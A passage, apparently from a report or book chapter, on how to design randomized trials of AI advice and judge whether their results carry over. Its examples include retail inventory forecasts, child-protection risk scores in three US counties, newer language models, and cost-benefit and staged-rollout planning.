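Suppose a company sells 20 products and can stock only 1,600 units in total. With the old forecast, it stocks and sells 80 units of each product. In a trial, it uses a new forecast for half the products and orders 100 units of each of those and 80 of each of the others. The orders total 1,800 units, so the company cuts each one by 10. It then sells 90 units of each product with the new forecast and 70 of each of the others, so the measured gain is 20 units per product. But if the company used the new forecast for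 every product, it would have to cut each order from 100 units to 80 and would sell no more than before.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, analyze this problem mathematically. In their model, forecasts determine orders automatically, but the same competition would arise if a buyer accepted the AI's forecasts. They compare three designs and find that whether the effect is overestimated or underestimated depends on how the new forecast improves on the old one.

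| Improvement in the forecast | Randomize products | Switch all products by period | Randomize each product in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects forecasts that were too low | Overstates the gain | Understates it | Gives an estimate no higher than randomizing products |
| Has the same average but less random error | About right with many products | Overstates the gain | Overstates the gain |

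Randomizing products works well when the new forecast only reduces random error, because the space requested for products using it does not rise on average, so they do not displace the others. The company can also avoid competition between the arms by switching all products between forecasts from day to day, but leftover stock then carries over. If the new forecast is higher, it leaves more unsold stock, so the company has to buy less on the next day with the old forecast, which makes the old forecast look more profitable than it is.

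Chen and colleagues also simulated trials using sales records for 50,000 store-product combinations from the Chinese grocer Dingdong Fresh, and the results were consistent with the theory. Estimates from randomizing products became more accurate as storage space increased, because stocking one product rarely left less room for another. They had to invent prices and costs, and each simulated trial lasted only seven days, so the errors may be larger or smaller in a real warehouse.

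The car-parts trial of merchants' forecast adjustments also compared groups of products. If those products shared storage space or a purchasing budget, one group could have gained some of its profit by taking space or money from the other.

*When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that on platforms where customers book from a limited supply of listings, spillovers usually bias the estimated size of an effect. But if a change moves the chance of a booking in the same direction however many listings are left, the usual test still keeps false positives at the intended rate. Such a platform can use an ordinary trial to learn whether a change has any effect, but not how large the effect would be for everyone. This result does not cover the 500 jobs, where advice changed who succeeded without changing how many did.

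A retailer with many warehouses can keep the trial arms from competing for space by randomizing whole warehouses. A retailer with only a few can randomize products instead and record how often space runs out during the trial. If space almost never runs out, competition for it should not distort the results.

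## Judging whether a result will hold after wide deployment

The result of a well-run trial may not hold for the next organization that adopts the same kind of AI adviser. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, places, tasks, times or AI systems. Child protection is a good field for studying it because several American counties have randomized access to similar risk scores and many more agencies may soon use them. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) announced federal money for pilots in places as different as Texas, New Jersey and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation.

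### Similar scores in three counties

The Colorado trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals (reports of maltreatment). In their February 2026 draft, Grimon and Mills report that access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. The estimate in an earlier draft was 29%. The newer estimate is 0.034 fewer admissions per child, from an average of 0.166, with a 95% interval from about 0.071 fewer to 0.003 more.

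Teams with the score still investigated about 30% of children but chose ones in greater danger. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, which suggests that these teams missed fewer children in danger. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams had no score.

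*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment.

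Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran a further trial in Douglas County, another Colorado county. The county introduced its score in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Grimon and Mills say that this trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but lacked the statistical power to show whether children were safer. The pandemic disrupted the trial. The trial also randomized which team had the score each day, so a family reported twice could move between arms. In the later Colorado trial, a family kept its original assignment.

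*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) is based on transcripts of 41 Douglas County meetings, which covered 207 reports, some with a score and some without. Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range. When a score disagreed with their own view, they usually explained it away, for example by saying it gave too much weight to the family's past. The researchers found only two decisions that a high score had changed.

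| | Colorado, 2020–22 | Northampton | Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the score | Teams of about five | Supervisors | Teams |
| Decision | Whether to investigate | Which cases need closer scrutiny | Whether to investigate |
| When they see it | After hearing the allegation, before settling on a response | With the usual case records | After a first discussion and assessment |
| Effect on decisions | Same number of investigations, but of children in greater danger | More placements and services for the highest-risk children | Some change in investigation rates |
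| Effect on children | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Fewer later reports of maltreatment | Too uncertain to tell |
| Suggested mechanism | Staff pay more attention to the new allegation | Staff pay more attention to high-scoring families | Staff mostly keep their first decision |

### What the second positive trial replicated

In both Colorado and Northampton, children appeared safer when staff could see a score and were free to disregard it. Neither trial found that the score widened racial disparities. Grimon and Mills estimate that it narrowed several disparities in children's health by 50% to 80%, but those changes could be due to chance. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result for the disparities combined, but the researchers have since traced that result to a problem with a software command.

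The Northampton trial's main safety result concerns later reports, so it does not replicate the fall in injuries. Later reports can be a poor measure of harm. In Colorado, hospital visits for likely maltreatment fell, but the fall in later reports, about 5%, was not significant. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and reports from school staff and other educators rose by 7.6%, but both changes could be due to chance. In Northampton, some of the fall in later reports may also have followed directly from the extra placements, since a child in foster care no longer lives with the reported family. The child may still be safer, but placement separates the family.

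The scores also worked in different ways. In Northampton, the score helped because supervisors directed more help to high-scoring children, but the Colorado score helped even though screening teams did not direct more investigations to them. This may be because the teams and supervisors were making different decisions. A screening team has to consider whether the new allegation meets the legal standard, while a supervisor with an open case can offer services because of the family's history. An agency therefore can't assume that it will get the Colorado result by copying the software, or the Northampton result by giving the score to a screening team.

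Timing may explain why the score had so little effect in Douglas County, where teams saw it after they had reached a view. The Colombian credit committees described earlier also rarely changed a provisional decision after seeing a score. But the two Colorado counties differed in other ways. A county could settle the question by randomizing whether teams see the score before or after their first discussion.

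A much larger, nonrandomized study of a similar score found small effects. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used about 130,000 observations from a large western county where a technical limitation made the score available in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals, but their decisions on higher-risk referrals did not change. The effects faded over time.

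All of this evidence also comes from closely related tools. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group in Auckland directed by Vaithianathan, built the score in the Colorado trial. Its announcement *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA* lists the Douglas and Northampton scores among its projects. The trials therefore show how one approach fared in different offices and provide little evidence about another developer's score.

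### Agencies and staff that are not like those in the trial

Organizations that agree to a trial tend to have good records and managers who are interested in evidence. In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, the head of human services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, says that states hesitate to adopt risk scores because they fear their data are poor. If their data are poor, their scores may be less accurate than those used by the agencies that ran the trials.

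The Colorado county also had a median income about 15% above the national average and investigated 30% of referrals, compared with about 50% nationally. An agency that already investigates half its referrals may have fewer endangered children left to find. Only 170 children in the trial were Black. The finding that the score reduced investigations of low-scoring Black children may rely on groups as small as 23, so a city where most referred children are Black would need its own evidence.

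The staff in a trial can also be unrepresentative. In these counties, ordinary teams received the score, so the results do not depend on enthusiasts, but many trials recruit volunteers. If 30% of staff volunteer and gain 8 percentage points from the advice, and the other 70% would gain only 1 point, the average gain after full deployment would be 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.1 points. A trial can avoid this overestimate by including everyone who would use the adviser, or it can at least record how volunteers differ from the rest.

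People may also behave differently because researchers are watching. One Douglas County caseworker said of the cameras, "this is why they're watching us." If both arms know they are in a trial, any extra care will partly cancel out when the arms are compared. The measured effect of advice will be too large only if being watched makes people use the advice better, such as by reading it when they would normally skip it. An organization can check this by recording how often staff open the advice during the trial and a year later.

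Help from researchers may be harder to expand than software. In Colorado, the developer trained staff with examples before the trial, and managers encouraged them to consult the score. At Penda Health's clinics, clinicians left fewer warnings unresolved only after managers began coaching them. A trial that combines training with advice measures their joint effect, so the organization should either pay for the same training everywhere or test a cheaper version in a randomized trial. The ten federal pilots will receive an average of $600,000 each, about twice the $280,000 that the Colorado score cost over two years.

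### Cases that change after the trial

The Colorado score was trained on referrals made between 2010 and 2014, and teams used it up to eight years later. Laws, reporting habits and local services can change a lot in that time. In Douglas County, investigation rates fell by 8% to 10% between 2020 and 2025, as the agency tried to correct the over-reporting of families of color. Eiermann and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to the updated version of the score or to later working practices.

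A score can also change the data used to judge it. These scores predict whether a child will enter foster care. If high scores lead to more placements, as they did in Northampton, the score will seem to predict placements better, even if it is no better at identifying danger. A new version trained on those placements would learn partly from decisions that the old one influenced. Hospital records are a useful check because the people who write them do not see the score.

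Agencies also need to check that the software still works as intended. Allegheny County once discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some inputs, so staff saw wrong scores. Recalculating a random sample of live scores each month would catch this kind of fault without a new trial.

Wide deployment can itself change the result. An agency with a fixed number of investigators can't give every high-scoring family more attention without giving other families less. Similarly, advice to Danish job seekers stopped helping when nearly everyone had it. Grimon and Mills looked for signs that families without the score did worse on days when more families had it. They found none, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out such an effect.

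The benefit may also fade as staff get used to the score. In Colorado, children referred in the last quarter of the trial showed no benefit. The researchers attribute this mainly to the short time left to observe hospital visits. They are probably right, but the same pattern would appear if staff were losing interest in the score.

Agencies may also use a score for purposes that nobody has tested. *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate* (LehighValleyNews.com) reports that, during a pilot phase, supervisors did not have to read a report that the first screener had rejected if it scored 8 or less. This use is close to automation, and a trial in which supervisors read the score with the records provides little evidence about it. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (US Administration for Children and Families, 2026) suggests further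 uses, such as assigning staff and matching children with foster carers. Each would need a separate trial, because a score that helps a team choose investigations could be useless for choosing a foster home.

### When a new model replaces the one in the trial

The child-protection scores come from fairly simple statistical models that can stay the same for years, but language models change much faster. By December 2026, newer language models had far surpassed those used in the best-known studies of their advice.

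| Study | Model | When people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-support staff | An early GPT model | From 2020 |
| BCG consultants and the misleading brand case | GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Kenyan business owners | GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Penda's randomized trial | An OpenAI model | April to July 2025 |
| Physicians in Pakistan | GPT-4o | June to August 2025 |

There is a good argument that these results are out of date. The value of advice depends on how often the AI is right when the person is wrong. In the example at the beginning, only the AI was right in 20% of cases and only the person in 8%, and advice raised the person's accuracy from 70% to 76.8%. Suppose a new model raises the 20% to 27% and lowers the 8% to 2%. If people accept good and bad advice as often as before, the gain almost doubles:

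0.27 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.127, or 12.7 percentage points

A trial of an older model is poor evidence against a newer one if it found no benefit, or if it found harm because the model made mistakes, as in the BCG brand case.

But even with a better model, how people use the advice still limits the benefit. In this example, the AI alone is now right in 95% of cases and the person with advice in 82.7%, so people lose 12.3 points by not always copying the AI, up from 5.2 with the old model. If they trusted the new model less and accepted only 20% of its good advice, they would gain 4.6 points, less than with the old model. Freelancers who hide their reliance on AI from an evaluator may keep doing so however good the AI becomes. A stronger model also can't account for a symptom that a health worker failed to notice, and it won't increase the number of jobs that applicants compete for.

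Old trials are more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting the size of an effect. If advice failed because it was wrong, a better model may fix the problem. If it failed because staff ignored it, had no time to act on it or couldn't tell good suggestions from bad, the organization should expect the same trouble until a new trial shows otherwise.

Giving the AI more information can also change how people work with it. Grimon and Mills think staff worked well with the Colorado score partly because it left the new allegation for them to assess. A language model that read the allegation might give better advice, but staff might then read the allegation less carefully. The trial didn't randomize what information the score used, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

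### Adjusting a result for a different mix of people

When a trial finds that advice helps some groups more than others, an organization can estimate its own average effect by reweighting:

expected effect = (share in group 1 × effect on group 1) + (share in group 2 × effect on group 2)

In the Kenyan trial, high-performing businesses gained about 15% and low performers lost about 10%. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = +2.5%. If three quarters of the businesses are low performers, the average is 0.25 × 15 − 0.75 × 10 = −3.75%. The average becomes negative once low performers make up more than 60% of the businesses.

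These figures are averages across businesses, which can differ from the change in total income. If each high performer earned three times as much as each low performer, the second group's total income would rise by 2.5%, even though its businesses lost 3.75% on average. A lender might care about the total, while a charity trying to reduce poverty would probably care more about the losses.

Reweighting assumes that the advice would have the same effect on each group in the new setting as in the trial, so the groups must capture every difference between the two settings that changes the effect. If low performers in Kenya lost money because they chose discounts badly, low performers elsewhere might not lose money, perhaps because their customers are more loyal. Every group in the new setting must also have been in the trial, because results from only small companies cannot be reweighted to estimate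 the effect on large ones.

A new program also has to define the groups as the Kenyan trial did, by applying the trial's cut-off to its own businesses. If it split them at their own median, it would always get two groups of equal size, and the adjustment would have no effect.

The Colorado results can be reweighted in the same way. The score reduced the harm index by about 0.315 standard deviations among the 15.7% of children who had recently been to hospital for a reason linked to possible maltreatment, and by only 0.001 among the rest. Together these give the trial's average reduction of 0.05. In a county where 8% of referred children had such a visit, the expected reduction would be:

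0.08 × 0.315 + 0.92 × 0.001 = 0.026 standard deviations

The reweighted estimate is about half the effect in the trial, with a rough 95% interval from a reduction of 0.06 to an increase of 0.01. A county with fewer such children therefore can't count on a benefit, even if the Colorado estimates are unbiased and the assumption holds. Reweighting corrects for a different mix of children, but not for different staff, services or software.

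### Deciding whether to deploy

Grimon and Mills estimate that the Colorado score saved the public about $1.25 million, against a cost of $280,000 over two years. About 20 fewer children had extremely high levels of harm, and maltreatment costs the public at least $62,500 per child. They add that the score would pay for itself even if only a quarter of the estimated saving was real.

That conclusion is less secure at the lower end of the confidence interval, where the score protected about 6 children and saved about $400,000. A quarter of that is $100,000, well below the cost. The researchers also hadn't registered this outcome in advance. The calculation is a reasonable case for using the score, but it doesn't show that another county would save money.

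Another organization can do its own calculation, including the cost of new errors and of staff time:

net value per case = (fall in missed cases × cost of a miss) − (rise in false alarms × cost of a false alarm) − staff time − software

Suppose a county screens 5,000 referrals a year. In its trial, a score lowers the share of referrals in which the team misses a child in danger from 4% to 3% (the interval for the reduction is 0.2 to 1.8 points). The score also raises the share of unnecessary investigations by 2 points. The county puts the cost of a miss at $20,000 and the cost of an unnecessary investigation, including the distress to the family, at $1,000. Five people each spend two extra minutes on every referral, which costs about $7 per referral. The software costs as much as Colorado's.

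| Per referral, in the first two years | Best estimate | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer missed children | +$200 | +$40 |
| More unnecessary investigations | −$20 | −$20 |
| Staff time | −$7 | −$7 |
| Software | −$28 | −$28 |
| Net value | +$145 | −$15 |

From the third year, software would cost about $3 per referral, as it did in Colorado, where maintenance was $15,000 a year. The net value at the lower end would then be +$10, and the county would break even over five years. The table treats the rise in unnecessary investigations as certain, though it would be uncertain. A fuller analysis would calculate the net value of each referral in the trial and put the interval around the average.

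The costs total $55 per referral and the best estimate of the benefit is $200, so the score is worth having in the first two years if at least 27.5% of the benefit remains outside the trial. The county could still gain from it if less training, weaker data or fading attention reduced the benefit considerably.

Requiring a positive value at the lower end is a cautious rule, and it isn't always right. A shop may not need it, because it can try a promising forecast and drop it next month if it fails. The choice is harder for a child-protection agency, which can't undo an unnecessary separation but, if the best estimate is right, will miss 50 more children for each year it goes without the score while waiting for certainty.

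### Keeping a randomized group without advice

A staged rollout lets the county start using the score while still measuring its effect. The county could use the score for a random half of households in the first year, and then for 80% or 90% if the results are good. Each household should stay in its assigned arm if someone reports it again. The margins below are for the estimated reduction in missed children after one year, assuming that the true reduction is 1 point and households are independent.

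| Share of referrals without the score | Referrals without it | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | ±1.0 points |
| 20% | 1,000 | ±1.3 points |
| 10% | 500 | ±1.8 points |

With only 10% of referrals in the group without the score, one county would need more than three years to bring the margin down to 1 point. Ten similar counties together could reach about 0.6 points in one year. The federal pilots would be a good opportunity to pool counties this way. Fox-Sowell reports in StateScoop that officials plan to track the pilots alongside data from a national foster-care initiative. A shared randomized comparison would separate the effect of a score from everything else that changes in the same year, which tracking alone would not do.

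Withholding the score from 500 referrals a year would mean missing about five more children if the best estimate is right, or one more if the lower end of the range is. The county should have an independent ethics board review that risk and should end the comparison once the benefit is clear. A retailer that withholds a forecast from a few products risks much less harm.

Over time, staff who see a score for 90% of families may also handle the other families better or worse than they did before. If so, comparing the two groups shows what would happen if the county stopped displaying the score. To learn what would have happened if the county had never adopted the score, researchers would have to keep some whole offices without it.

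### When to stop or test again

The county should decide in advance what would make it stop using the score. In this example, the score is worth its costs over the first two years only if it reduces missed children by at least 0.275 points, so the county could stop if the whole interval for the reduction falls below that figure. It could also pause the score immediately if a review linked the score to a serious mistake, or if recalculated scores no longer matched the ones on the screen.

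Checking a trial's results repeatedly as data come in makes false alarms more likely. If an adviser has no effect and the county tests for an effect ten times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%. The plan should therefore fix the number of checks and use a stricter threshold at each.

An update to the AI should trigger a new test, even if the supplier calls it an improvement. The county can begin by running the old and new versions on 1,000 recent referrals without showing the results to decision-makers. If the versions give materially different advice on 60 of them, experts can focus on those, without knowing which version gave which advice. This takes little effort and should catch an update that is plainly worse.

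The initial test can't show how staff will respond to the new version's advice. If the new version passes, the county can randomly assign households to the old or new version for a few months, while keeping the group without a score. Staff may have learned when the old version tended to be wrong, and that knowledge could mislead them about the new one. The county should compare how often staff follow good and bad advice from each version, and keep the old one available until the results are in.
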